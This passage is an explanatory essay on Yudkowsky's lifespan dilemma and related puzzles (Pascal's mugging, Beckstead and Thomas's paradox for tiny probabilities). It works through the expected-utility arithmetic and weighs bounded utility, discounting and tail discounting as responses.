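# Yudkowsky's lifespan dilemma and the trouble with unbounded utility

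## The offer, its arithmetic and the argument behind it

The lifespan dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, published it in September 2009 as *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a post on the blog LessWrong. He based it on an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer and fellow contributor. In it, a person already has a good chance of an extremely long life. Omega, a perfectly reliable being, offers to lengthen that life enormously in exchange for a tiny reduction in the chance of getting it, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks worth taking, but a person who accepts them all will almost certainly die within the hour.

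The puzzle matters because it seems to affect not only people who reason badly about large numbers, but also people who follow the standard theory of rational choice exactly and think that the value of a longer life has no upper limit.

### Utility, bounds and towers

On the standard theory, an agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for that agent, and ranks gambles by their expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A ticket with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. The agent should prefer the ticket to a guaranteed outcome worth 4 and give it up for a guaranteed outcome worth 6.

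Utility need not be proportional to years lived. Suppose someone values a life of L years at L/(L + 100). A hundred years then has a utility of 0.5, 900 years has 0.9, 9,900 years has 0.99, and no lifespan reaches 1. This function is bounded, meaning that its values never exceed some fixed finite number. Suppose instead that utility is the base-10 logarithm of L, so that ten years is worth 1, a hundred years 2 and a thousand years 3. This function also flattens out as L grows, but it is unbounded, because a long enough life can exceed any given utility. A utility of 1,000, for example, takes 10^1000 years, which is still a finite number. Much of what follows depends on this difference between growing slowly and having a limit.

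The lifespans Omega offers are too long for ordinary notation. The shortest is 10^(10^10) years, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Yudkowsky writes them using tetration, or repeated exponentiation, which he marks with a double caret. The expression 10^^n means a tower of n tens, worked out from the top down, so 10^^2 is 10^10, or ten billion, and 10^^3 is 10^(10^10). Adding another ten to the tower gives a 1 followed by as many zeros as the previous number.

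### Omega's trades

At the start of *The Lifespan Dilemma*, the reader has an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years (10^^3) and a 20% chance of dying in an hour. Omega's salesman first offers to trade this, for one penny, for a 79.99992% chance of living 10^(10^(10^10)) years (10^^4). The new survival probability is 99.9999% of the old one, so the chance of dying within the hour rises from 20% to 20.00008%.

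To rule out some easy objections, Yudkowsky stipulates that the long-lived person will not run out of memory or other physical resources, and that anyone who finds "years" ambiguous at this scale may count computing operations instead. Several readers asked in the comments how anyone could come to trust such an offer. Others answered that Omega's word is beyond doubt by convention, so the only question is whether the trades are worth taking.

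The next trade is free, and it again exponentiates the lifespan and multiplies the survival probability by 99.9999%. The salesman keeps offering the same terms, and the customer keeps accepting, until the customer has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of living 10^^(2,302,360,800) years and will otherwise die in an hour. The salesman then offers to swap this for the original gamble for another penny. The customer accepts, and has now spent two cents to return to an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years.

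The figures hold up. After n trades the survival probability is 0.8 × 0.999999^n. Setting that equal to 10^-1000 and taking logarithms gives

n = (1000 ln 10 + ln 0.8) / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 2,302,360,798.

The starting lifespan is a tower of three tens and each trade adds one layer, so 2,302,360,798 trades build a tower 2,302,360,801 layers high. Yudkowsky's tower is one layer shorter, which corresponds to stopping one trade earlier, when the survival probability is still a little over one part in a million above 10^-1000.

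The salesman then begins a second series. At no charge and with no loss of probability, he raises the customer's prospect to an 80% chance of 10^^10 years. For a penny more he will tetrate it, to 10^^(10^^10) years, a tower whose height is itself a tower of ten tens. The survival probability falls to 79.999999992%, a cut of one part in ten billion. The customer, having seen where the first series led, says no. The salesman replies that this one trade adds far more life than the whole first series did and reduces the probability far less. Someone who took those trades needs to explain why they would turn down this one. He admits that he plans to repeat this offer too, down to a survival probability of something like 1/(10^^^20), where the triple caret stands for repeated tetration.

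### When a trade is worth taking

Give death within the hour a utility of 0. Let p be the current survival probability, L the lifespan on offer now and M the longer lifespan that Omega proposes, and write U for the utility function. The present gamble has an expected utility of p × U(L), and the new one has 0.999999 × p × U(M). Leaving the penny aside, an expected-utility maximizer should accept whenever the second is larger. The p cancels, and the condition becomes

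U(M) / U(L) > 1/0.999999 ≈ 1.000001.

The longer life has to be better than the shorter one by slightly more than one part in a million. Because p cancels, this threshold doesn't depend on how far the survival probability has already fallen. A person with a one-in-a-billion chance of survival has the same reason to accept the next trade as a person with an 80% chance.

Someone whose utility is only logarithmic in lifespan still meets this condition by a huge margin. Yudkowsky calls logarithmic utility a pessimistic assumption, because money presumably loses its value faster than life does. On the first trade, the logarithm rises from 10^10 to 10^(10^10), when a rise of about ten thousand would have been enough. Taking the logarithm twice gives a utility that rises from 10 to ten billion, which also meets the condition.

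One commenter objected that the one-in-a-million risk becomes more serious with every trade, because the person has a longer life to lose, so people with the longest lifespans should be the most cautious. The expected loss does grow, and the condition above already includes it on the U(L) side. But as another commenter replied, the loss grows in proportion to the lifespan the person already has, and the next exponentiation produces a far longer one.

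Some unbounded utility functions grow slowly enough to halt the first series. Suppose a person's utility is the height of the tower, so that 10^^3 years is worth 3 and 10^^4 years is worth 4. A trade from height h to height h + 1 is then worthwhile only while (h + 1)/h is above 1.000001, which stops being true at a height of 999,999. The person would quit there with a survival probability of about 29%, rather than go on to near-certain death. But the second series starts by raising the height from 10 to 10^^10 for one part in ten billion, and the same person should accept at once. This is presumably why Yudkowsky has his salesman call after the fleeing customer that he has even faster-growing functions to show. If utility is unbounded, Omega can name an M that satisfies the condition for any lifespan L. If utility has a ceiling, no M is long enough once the utility of L is within one part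 in a million of that ceiling.

### From one jump to a chain

At the end of *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky reports an argument by Dai that reduces unbounded utility to absurdity with a single trade instead of a series. It starts with an 80% chance of living some large number of years, N, and a tiny probability, which in the post is 1/(3^^^3), where 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. If utility is unbounded, some lifespan has more than 0.8 × 3^^^3 times the utility of N years. An expected-utility maximizer must then give up the 80% chance of N years for a 1/(3^^^3) chance of the longer life. Dai assumed that nobody should be willing to do this and concluded that the utility of lifespan is bounded.

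Dai had reasoned in a similar way nine years before. Robin Hanson, an economist, had remarked on a mailing list that the utility of a year of life might in principle grow faster than the rate at which people discount the future, in which case an endless life would have infinite total utility. Dai (2000), in *Re: Value of Long Lives*, replied with a thought experiment about a genie who offers one wish, which may contain infinitely many smaller wishes. The person must first undergo a year of torture, and the wish then has only a 1% chance of coming true. Suppose that chance is lowered until the person refuses. Dividing the disutility of the torture by the probability at that point gives the person's maximum utility. Someone who counts the torture as −1 and refuses at one in a thousand has a maximum of 1,000. For a person with unbounded utility the procedure would never end, because at any odds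 some wish is good enough to justify the torture. Hanson (2000), replying under the same title, called this a better response than his own. The game theorist Robert Aumann had made an argument of the same one-jump form in 1977 when discussing the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinitely many possible payoffs, all finite, but an infinite expected value.

A single jump is fairly easy to resist. A person can find the 1/(3^^^3) chance ridiculous and conclude, with Dai, that utility must be bounded. Yudkowsky accepted that Dai's inference from unbounded utility was correct, but he added a path of small steps between the two gambles, which makes refusal harder to defend. Suppose someone likes every trade on the path and still prefers the starting gamble to the final one. Their preferences are then circular, and the salesman can charge them a penny each way, out and back, for as long as he likes.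 To avoid this, the salesman says, "you've got to refuse some particular step along the way". The person must then explain why a one-in-a-million risk was worth running for the previous exponentiation but not for this one.

steven0461 and Yudkowsky, in *Lifespan Dilemma*, the LessWrong wiki's entry on the subject, put the two presentations side by side. When someone sees only the start and the end, the start looks better however long the promised life is. When the same person sees the chain, the end looks better. They conclude that rejecting the dilemma seems to require either a bounded utility function or giving up the maximization of expected utility.

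Yudkowsky introduces the dilemma as the big sister of the philosopher Derek Parfit's better-known Repugnant Conclusion. The post's version of Parfit's puzzle begins with a million happy people. Adding one person whose life is barely worth living doesn't seem bad, since that life is still worth living, and then sharing resources more fairly seems good. Repeating these steps eventually produces a world of a billion people at bare subsistence. Most people find that world worse than the first, even though every change looked like an improvement.

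Yudkowsky thinks he can answer Parfit by separating two meanings of "barely worth living". A life may be good enough that its owner would not end it, yet not good enough that anyone should set out to create it. If each added life really is worth celebrating, he argues, then a billion small celebrations outweigh a million large ones, and the conclusion feels repugnant only because people fail to multiply. He adds that someone who cares about average welfare, as he suspects he does himself, can refuse the first addition. This may not dispose of the Repugnant Conclusion, and commenters under the post disputed that it does. No similar answer is available for Omega's trades, because they involve one person whose life is good throughout, and a probability of 99.9999% has only one meaning. Yudkowsky says that the dilemma "actually confuses me", and that his intuitive responses get stranger the harder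 he presses for an answer.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) have since given this kind of puzzle a general treatment in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, published in *Noûs*. In their opening example, God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket good for ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket that is good for 10^50,000 years but works with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

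The devil's terms are much less generous than Omega's. Someone who values years in proportion to their number should accept all 50,000 trades, since each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Someone who values every tenfold increase equally would stop after 999 trades, with roughly a 37% chance of 10^999 years, but would accept every one of Omega's offers. Beckstead and Thomas's argument does not depend on these particular figures or on years of life. The payoff could be the number of people helped. The paradox remains as long as the devil can raise the payoff enough to make each slight fall in probability look worth accepting.

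From this they conclude that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive. A theory is timid if there is some payoff, and some slight decrease in its probability, that no finite increase in the payoff would make up for. It is reckless if, for any sure payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure one. It is non-transitive if it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

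The proof starts with a certain payoff and a theory that is not timid. Under such a theory, a large enough payoff always more than makes up for a slight decrease in probability. Repeating this trade can lower the probability from 1 to any positive number, with each prospect better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. The theory is therefore reckless, because it ranks a tiny chance of something vast above a sure good.

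The chain could get stuck if the decreases keep shrinking, as in the series 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, which approaches 0.5 but never passes it. Beckstead and Thomas define timidity to rule this out. A theory counts as timid only if, on every possible standard of what is slight, it resists some slight decrease. Every such standard treats all the numbers in some interval around 0.5 as close to 0.5. Once the series has entered that interval, one slight decrease can bring it to exactly 0.5 and another can take it below. The same holds at any other potential barrier, and a finite number of decreases is always enough to complete the chain.

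Dai's one-jump argument reappears here as a result about expected value. If value is unbounded, then for any payoff x and any probability p, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of y has a higher expected value than x for sure. Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value is therefore reckless if they put no upper bound on value and timid if they do. They cannot be non-transitive, because they rank all prospects by a single number.

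Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside. They say their arguments could count in its favour, but they are not inclined to accept it. Their proof doesn't use expected utility, so any theory that replaces expected utility must also be timid, reckless or non-transitive. Dropping expected utility, which the LessWrong wiki lists as one of two ways out of Omega's offer, therefore doesn't avoid the choice between these three.

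## Limiting or discounting the value of a longer life

One way to be timid is to keep expected utility but cap how good a life can be, however long it lasts. The cap stops Omega's chain of offers at a point we can find with a short calculation.

### What a ceiling does to the trades

Call the ceiling C, so that no lifespan has a utility above C, and let death within the hour be worth 0 as before. The person starts with an expected utility of 0.8 × U(L₀), where L₀ is 10^(10^10) years. An expected-utility maximizer never accepts a trade that lowers this figure. After any number of accepted trades, the survival probability p and the promised lifespan L must therefore satisfy

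p × U(L) ≥ 0.8 × U(L₀).

Since U(L) is at most C, it follows that

p ≥ 0.8 × U(L₀)/C.

So the survival probability can't fall below 0.8 times the share of the maximum that the starting life already provides. If that share is one half, the floor is 40%. Each trade multiplies the survival probability by 0.999999, so it stays above the floor for at most 693,146 trades. The first series contains more than two billion trades. The salesman can't lower the floor by using tetration, because the floor doesn't depend on how long the promised lives are.

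With most bounded utility functions, the person would stop trading much sooner. They would accept all 693,146 trades only if utility rose by about a millionth each time while the lifespan grew exponentially. With the function L/(L + 100), the utility of the starting life is already so close to its upper bound that the person refuses the first trade.

A ceiling on value also gives the reason the salesman demands for refusing one particular step. Each trade carries the same risk but leaves less room for improvement. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, the next life may contain vastly more years without being much more valuable, so it doesn't justify even a tiny extra risk.

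The ceiling has to be in the right place, however. If the starting life provides a thousandth of the maximum, the floor is 0.08%. If it provides only 1/10^1000 of the maximum, the floor is low enough to permit the entire first series. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post defending bounded utility, raised the general difficulty that a ceiling at some practical figure looks like insensitivity to scale, while one as high as the power towers is no different in practice from having none. The post's author replied that the ceiling was very high, above their hopes for humanity but not wildly so.

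### Discounting later years

A commenter under *The Lifespan Dilemma* proposed limiting the value of a longer life by discounting later years, as economists commonly do with later benefits. A life would be worth the sum of B^t × u_t over all its years, where u_t is the value of year t on its own and B is a factor below one. An endless life can then have a finite value today.

Suppose B is 0.99 and every year is equally good in itself, with a value of 1. A life of N years is worth

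1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(N−1) = 100 × (1 − 0.99^N),

and an endless life is worth 100. The first 1,000 years hold all but about 0.004% of that. By 1,375 years the missing part is below one in a million, so from then on no extension, even to eternity, is worth a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of survival. Omega's starting life is far past that point, and the person refuses the first trade.

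The commenter allowed the years to get better, as long as they improve more slowly than the discount reduces their value. If each year is 1% better than the last, the sum still converges, to 10,000, and the person still refuses. If each year is 2% better, the discounted value of a year rises by about 1% annually, the total grows without limit, and Omega's trades are attractive again. Discounting stops the chain only for someone who expects life to improve slowly enough.

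Discounting also has an odd consequence within a single life. At B = 0.99, all the years after the first thousand, continuing forever, are worth about 38 hours of life now, so the person should give up that whole future for two more good days this week. A smaller discount only postpones this. At a thousandth of a percent a year, the person stops caring about one-in-a-million improvements after roughly 1.4 million years.

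Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of preference before he wrote the dilemma. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, summarizes his January 2008 post as holding that people shouldn't care less about the future than about the present. Another commenter on the dilemma called discounting "a preference statement, not a logical shortcoming". This commenter would choose one average lifespan for certain over an even chance of ten lifespans or immediate death, and wouldn't want to be changed into someone who preferred the gamble. A person with the 0.99 factor makes the same choice, since 80 years are worth about 55 and half of 800 years' value is about 50. But so does anyone for whom ten lifespans are less than twice as good as one, so the example supports diminishing value but is little evidence on whether a year matters less because it comes later. Philosophers haven't settled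 that question. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, notes that common sense accepts some ways of caring about when things happen and rejects others, and that the difference is surprisingly hard to justify.

### Utility that grows very slowly

To try to avoid a ceiling, another commenter suggested a utility function that is logarithmic over one range of lifespans, the logarithm of a logarithm over the next, and so on. In general, it would be the inverse of whatever function Omega used to make the numbers big. The commenter doubted that this was very clever but thought it close to how people deal with such numbers.

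For example, someone who values a life by the height of its tower of exponents quits the first series of offers at a survival probability of about 29%. Omega's offer of tetration starts this person trading again, and because every later tetration is just as generous, they never have a reason to stop.

A utility function that grows more slowly can also stop the trades when Omega uses tetration. Let utility be the number of tetrations, so that a life of 10^^^n years is worth n. Each trade now adds one to n and cuts the survival probability by one part in ten billion, so the person who starts at 80% stops when n reaches about ten billion, with a survival probability of again about 29%. Omega then moves on to an operation that repeats the triple caret, and the trading resumes.

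Another commenter tried to counter all such operations at once by suggesting that utility might grow only as fast as the length of the shortest computer program that prints a number as big as the lifespan. A program for 10^^^20 is only slightly longer than one for 10^^20, so extra carets add very little utility.

Dai replied with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number that any program up to a given length can print before stopping. Its value is always finite, but it eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute. Omega can promise BusyBeaver(10^n) years. No program much shorter than 10^n can print a number that large, so the life has a utility of about 10^n, and raising n by one makes it ten times as good. The person should then accept any cut in the survival probability of less than tenfold in exchange for raising n by one. Enough of these trades lead to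 a 1/(3^^^3) chance of a life that is still finite.

The commenter asked how Omega could describe such lifespans and convince anyone that they were long enough. Dai replied that if no description could convince a person, that person's utility function is "effectively bounded". This reply covers every slowly growing utility function, because either Omega can describe a good enough life or the function is bounded in effect.

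### Can someone decide to have a ceiling?

Even if a ceiling on utility solves the puzzle, it may not be available to everyone. pengvado, a commenter in the same discussion, accepted bounded utility for people whose utility is in fact bounded, but insisted that "the utility function isn't up for grabs". A person who cares about something without limit can't avoid the dilemma by adopting a bounded function, because they would be pursuing something other than what they care about.

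Dai asked how this fit with the view, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that moral arguments can and should sometimes persuade people. The argument that unbounded utility leads to absurd decisions seemed to him coherent and possibly persuasive. Another participant tried to reconcile the two positions by comparing a person's values to the prime numbers, which don't change when mathematicians discover something new about them. Dai was not sure that people have fixed utility functions to discover.

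Dai's position seems stronger, since people have no direct access to their utility functions and must infer them partly from cases like this. Someone horrified by the end of the chain has some evidence that they never valued lifespan without limit, but the appeal of each single trade is evidence that they did. Another commenter in the thread accepted that absurd consequences can be grounds for changing one's preferences, but added that the absurdity comes from the preferences and the decision rule together, so the rule might need changing instead.

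The same comment described an absurdity on the other side. Suppose Omega leaves the survival probability at 80% and asks for one penny to raise the lifespan from 10^^3 to 10^^4 years. A person close enough to the ceiling will keep the penny, even though the trade adds no risk. *The Lifespan Dilemma* gives a reason to think this would be a mistake. Yudkowsky points out that a computer that can simulate one mind of a given size needs only an exponential increase in power to simulate every possible mind of that size. Someone whose life was extended in this way could explore a whole space in which they had been a single point, which sounds like more than a trivial improvement.

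Defenders of a ceiling on utility mostly appeal to introspection. One commenter on the dilemma could see that one of Omega's numbers was bigger than another, but cared about the difference no more than about an extra dollar on top of a billion. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* similarly reports that, when imagining an ideal world, further changes seem to bring it closer to an optimum, whereas under an unbounded function large improvements would always remain possible. This is weak evidence about lives of 10^^4 years, because nobody can imagine one, and people may be indifferent between two lifespans only because they can't tell them apart. The post also cites a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that someone with unbounded utility can be led to accept an infinite series of bets that are each favourable but together guarantee a loss. A commenter replied that some infinite sums give different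 answers when their terms are grouped differently, and nobody concludes from this that there is a largest integer. That reply doesn't apply to Omega's chain of offers, which needs only finitely many trades.

Another argument for a ceiling comes from physics. The commenter who had proposed the slowly growing function accepted a bound because a finite universe has only finitely many ways to arrange its matter, which limits the number of things anyone could build, discover or enjoy, and even the number of theorems a brain could hold. Others replied that a person with 10^^10 years to think would probably revise any limit they had set, and that Omega's offers already require a universe able to support such lives. The commenter eventually conceded that the physical limit on fun doesn't seem to apply to Omega and so doesn't repair the paradox. The concession was right, since Yudkowsky had stipulated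 that memory and physical resources would not run out.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have published a later answer. A reader under the original post asked whether his thinking had changed since September 2009, apparently without getting a reply. The wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky names bounded utility as one way to reject the dilemma but doesn't recommend it. His 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle* discusses the related problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger's unsupported claim about vast stakes seems to dominate the calculation. The post focuses on how improbable such claims should be, and warns that someone who starts with a low enough probability would have to keep disbelieving even after seeing enormous evidence. This doesn't help with Omega's offers, because their odds are stipulated.

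### The costs of timidity in other choices

Refusing Omega commits a person to refusing other offers that look even better. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle ticket with a 0.1 probability of winning. A winning ticket activates a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An improved mechanism saves 10,000, but it has a 1% failure rate and saves only 999 if it fails. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each new version saves ten times as many people as the last with probability 0.099, and one fewer with probability 0.001. After a thousand improvements, the mechanism saves 10^1003 people with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody.

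By transitivity, if every change is an improvement, the last version is better than the first. On a timid theory, the original 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people may be at least as good as a 0.099 chance of saving any number, in which case one of the changes is not an improvement. The same result follows from any timid theory, though the numbers may differ. If saving n lives is worth n/(n + 100), for example, the first six changes are improvements and the seventh is not. The seventh change adds a 9.9% chance of saving nine billion more lives, which this function values less than a 0.1% chance of saving one life.

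Timid theories can also make a choice depend on things the chooser can't affect. Suppose n people will exist in a distant galaxy with probability p, whatever anyone here does. One option creates n people in our galaxy with a tiny probability q, in circumstances where the distant people don't exist. The other creates a trillion times as many people here whenever the distant people do exist, so its probability is p, which is a trillion times q. The second option looks far better. But across both galaxies, the first gives n people with probability p + q, and the second gives a much larger number with the slightly lower probability p. Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid theory must, in some case of this form, deny that the second option is better.

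This objection is less damaging to a ceiling on the value of one's own lifespan, because a person's own years don't occur in unreachable galaxies, and it isn't obviously strange for the value of another year to depend on how many that person has already had. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of additional happy years is bounded, but they allow that it might be, and they find a bound less plausible for other goods. They are especially sceptical of a lower bound, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. Someone could limit the value of good years only, but would then face a mirror image of Omega's chain built from years of misery.

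Their coin toss does apply to a single life. In one gamble, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails an hour of misery. In the other, heads brings 10^80 happy years and tails an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the upper limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and the first gamble is better. The probabilities are one half, so the strangeness of tiny probabilities can't explain this verdict. With the 0.99 discount factor, the extra years add less than one part in 10^(43 million) to the value of the happy life.

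A person might defend this as caution, saying that every year is as good as the last but that utility levels off because they dislike risk. Beckstead and Thomas think the required caution is implausibly extreme. More moderate risk aversion doesn't stop the chain of trades. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a separate function adjusts the probabilities to reflect attitudes to risk. If that function squares them, each of Omega's trades lowers the weight on survival by about two parts in a million instead of one, and anyone with an ordinary unbounded utility function still accepts.

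A person whose utility has a ceiling may still favor policies that are very unlikely to help. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that the past was equally good, but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide its horrors. One policy gives a modest benefit to everyone alive if the accepted history is true. Another gives a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real. If the accepted history is true, the world is already near the ceiling, so benefits to everyone add almost nothing. If it is false, the world is much further from the ceiling, so helping a few people counts for much more. The person with bounded utility may therefore choose the second policy, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

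## Setting small probabilities aside, or stopping part-way

Someone who thinks longer lives are better without limit can still try to resist Omega, either by changing how small probabilities count or by deciding to stop. Yudkowsky raised the problem of small probabilities two years before the dilemma, in a puzzle that doesn't specify the odds.

### The mugger and the leverage penalty

In *Pascal's Mugging*, a post from October 2007, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a common formal version of Occam's razor makes it hard to be certain enough. It gives each hypothesis a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) that halves with every extra bit in the hypothesis's shortest description. Since 3^^^^3 takes very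 little space to describe, a threat to kill that many people isn't much less probable than a threat to kill a thousand, and the stakes are vastly higher. Yudkowsky considered a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives practically 3^^^^3, so an expected-utility maximizer pays. Yudkowsky would sooner have questioned his grasp of rationality than paid, and he left the problem open.

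One response is that the stranger is just as likely to kill people because of the payment, so the two tiny probabilities cancel. Yudkowsky replied in *Pascal's Muggle* that they wouldn't cancel exactly, and that with stakes this large the slightest imbalance would determine which choice is better. A related argument works better against infinite stakes. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (October 2025) argues that for every possible action there is a conceivable god who rewards it with infinite utility, so all actions are equally good. The post presents this as an objection to infinite utilities, but not quite to unbounded ones.

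The size of the claim matters too. Bostrom retold the story in a philosophy journal in 2009, in *Pascal's mugging*, with a mugger who offered a quintillion days of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this far too few, because he would happily assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random stranger having such powers. He reckoned that a number needs at least two exponentiations to outgrow the penalty for complexity.

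Omega's offer differs from Pascal's mugging because the mugging leaves the probability unspecified, as steven0461 and Yudkowsky note. The victim has to estimate it from a stranger's word, and may do so badly. In a comment on the 2007 post, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Hanson suggested a reason to make the estimate much lower. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, very few of those N people can be the one who decides. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore put the chance of being in that position at roughly 1/N. With this "leverage penalty", a bigger N raises the stakes and lowers the probability by the same factor, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

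Evidence can still change the answer. Suppose the mugger tears a hole in the sky, which is a billion times more likely if the story is true. The story's probability rises from 1/N to a billion over N, the expected number of lives saved rises to about a billion, and the victim should pay. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever, since the victim would pay while still thinking the story absurdly improbable. He also kept the penalty for complexity, because without it a 1/N chance of saving N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives and so on would add up to an infinite expectation. He tentatively accepted the combination because he had no better idea, and called the problem "wide-open".

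None of this lowers the odds Omega offers, because Yudkowsky stipulates them. Each trade also concerns one person's lifespan, so nobody needs to be in an improbable position of power over others. Yudkowsky thought the penalty could apply to points in a causal network as well as to people, which might extend it to the moments of a single long life. That would give someone who actually met Omega a reason to distrust it, but the thought experiment rules out this distrust.

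A ceiling on utility also defeats the mugger by limiting what any threat or promise can be worth, but *If you truly have a bounded utility function*, a LessWrong post from December 2012, describes a mugger who succeeds despite the ceiling. Suppose a billion years of fun is worth 80, a googol (10^100) years is worth 99, and 4^^^^4 years is worth almost exactly 100, the maximum. A stranger tells someone who has already lived 4^^^^4 years that those years were an illusion, that they are really only a billion years old, and that five dollars will extend their life to a googol years. The stranger is lying, but if the claim were true, paying would gain 19 units, and nothing else the person could buy would add more than a tiny amount. They should therefore pay, for the same reason that the utopians in Beckstead and Thomas's example attend to an improbable conspiracy. According to a clarification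 added to the post, someone's utility might come close to the maximum only at incomprehensibly large lifespans, which postpones the problem.

### Doubting Omega

Several commenters on *The Lifespan Dilemma* distrusted Omega anyway. One wrote a dialogue in which the human asks for a hundred-millionth of the promised lifespan in advance, as evidence that Omega can deliver. Omega spots the trick, which is that dividing 10^(10^(10^10)) years by a hundred million removes only eight of the number's 10^(10^10) zeros. Christian Szegedy argued that nobody could collect enough evidence to trust another being completely. He thought someone who met a godlike being doing impossible things should conclude that their own brain had malfunctioned, because that explanation is simpler. According to another comment, a person with so much computing time would probably simulate their own past, including this conversation,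 and so couldn't tell whether they were already inside the simulation.

Such doubts change the problem, and one reader compared them to solving the puzzle of the fox, the goose and the bag of grain by looking for a second boat. Another reader agreed but thought the doubts were worth raising, especially by someone who could also solve the puzzle as stated.

Even if we allow doubts about Omega's honesty, a fixed amount of doubt isn't enough to justify refusing the trades. Suppose a person thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that Omega is honest, expects to die within the hour otherwise, and values lifespan logarithmically. The first trade is still well worth taking, because it raises the utility of survival so much. Doubt gives this person reason to refuse only if it grows about as fast as the promised utility, which requires something like a leverage penalty.

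### Discarding the best outcomes

A person could instead accept Omega's odds but refuse to let very small probabilities influence a decision. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post from 2015, defends this response to the mugger. It argues that such probabilities violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but admits that the cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. With Omega, this approach can easily backfire, because the small probability in each trade is the added risk of death. Someone who ignored one-in-a-million possibilities trade by trade would ignore that risk and accept every trade.

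One commenter on the dilemma avoided this by removing the best 5% of outcomes, by probability, from the gamble as a whole and averaging the rest. Under this rule, a 1% chance of a million years, with death in 20 years otherwise, counts as 20 years, which is worse than 50 years for certain. A 10% chance of 19,000 years, with immediate death otherwise, keeps half of its winning probability, so it counts as (5/95) × 19,000 = 1,000 years, which is better than 500 years for certain.

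Applied to Omega's gambles, the rule gives a survival probability p and lifespan L a value of

(p − 0.05)/0.95 × U(L).

Under any utility function that grows fast enough, such as the logarithm, each trade raises this value as long as the survival probability p stays above 5%. The person therefore accepts 2,772,587 of the more than two billion trades in the first series, which is the largest whole number n for which 0.8 × 0.999999^n > 0.05. The person then has just over a 5% chance of surviving the hour.

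The threshold determines where the trading stops. A threshold of one in a million, which might seem right for dealing with muggers, lets Omega reduce the person's chance of survival to about one in a million. To keep that chance above 50%, the person would have to discard the best half of the outcomes in every decision, and would then give no value to a 40% chance of a cure for a fatal illness.

The commenter also found a case where the rule conflicts with itself. A person with $100 can stake it on a 10% chance of $10,000. With the best 5% discarded, the gamble is worth about $526, so they accept. If they win, they can stake the $10,000 on a 10% chance of $1 million, and by the same reasoning they accept again. Together the gambles give a 1% chance of $1 million, which is worthless under the rule. The commenter's fix was to apply the rule once, to a plan for all the choices ahead. The person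 might plan to take the first gamble and refuse the second, or to take the second with some chosen probability. Here it is best to plan on refusing the second, because the million always falls in the discarded 5%. Omega's trades don't create this conflict, since no chance resolves until the trading is over. The conflict would arise if Omega came back with a new series each time the person survived. Two rounds, each ending near 5%, would leave an overall survival probability of about a quarter of 1%.

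Beckstead and Thomas work out a more careful version, which they call tail discounting. They start from a suggestion the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli made in a 1714 letter, to treat very small probabilities as zero. Taken literally, this makes the verdict depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny probability, and ignoring all of them leaves nothing to evaluate. Tail discounting instead uses the probability of getting a payoff at least as good as a given one, and the probability of getting one at least as bad. If either probability is below a set threshold, the given payoff counts as extreme. Options are ranked by the expected value of the other payoffs, and extreme payoffs only break ties.

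Tail discounting excludes the worst outcomes as well as the best, unlike the commenter's rule. With a 5% threshold for the worst outcomes, a 4% risk of immediate death would matter only in a tie. The commenter had also considered a cut-off for bad outcomes, but thought 5% was too high and saw no objective way to choose a lower figure.

Tail discounting does better than a ceiling on utility when the probabilities are moderate. In the coin-toss example from the previous section, it would normally agree with expected value and favor the gamble with vastly more happy years. Near the threshold, however, Beckstead and Thomas show that it makes creating 10^80 lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent greater. It also still favors some long shots just above the threshold. If the threshold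 is 0.00001 and value is unbounded, then for any sure payoff, a 0.000011 chance of some larger payoff is better. Beckstead and Thomas see no threshold that excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else, though they allow that a vague threshold might help.

### Paying to keep what one has

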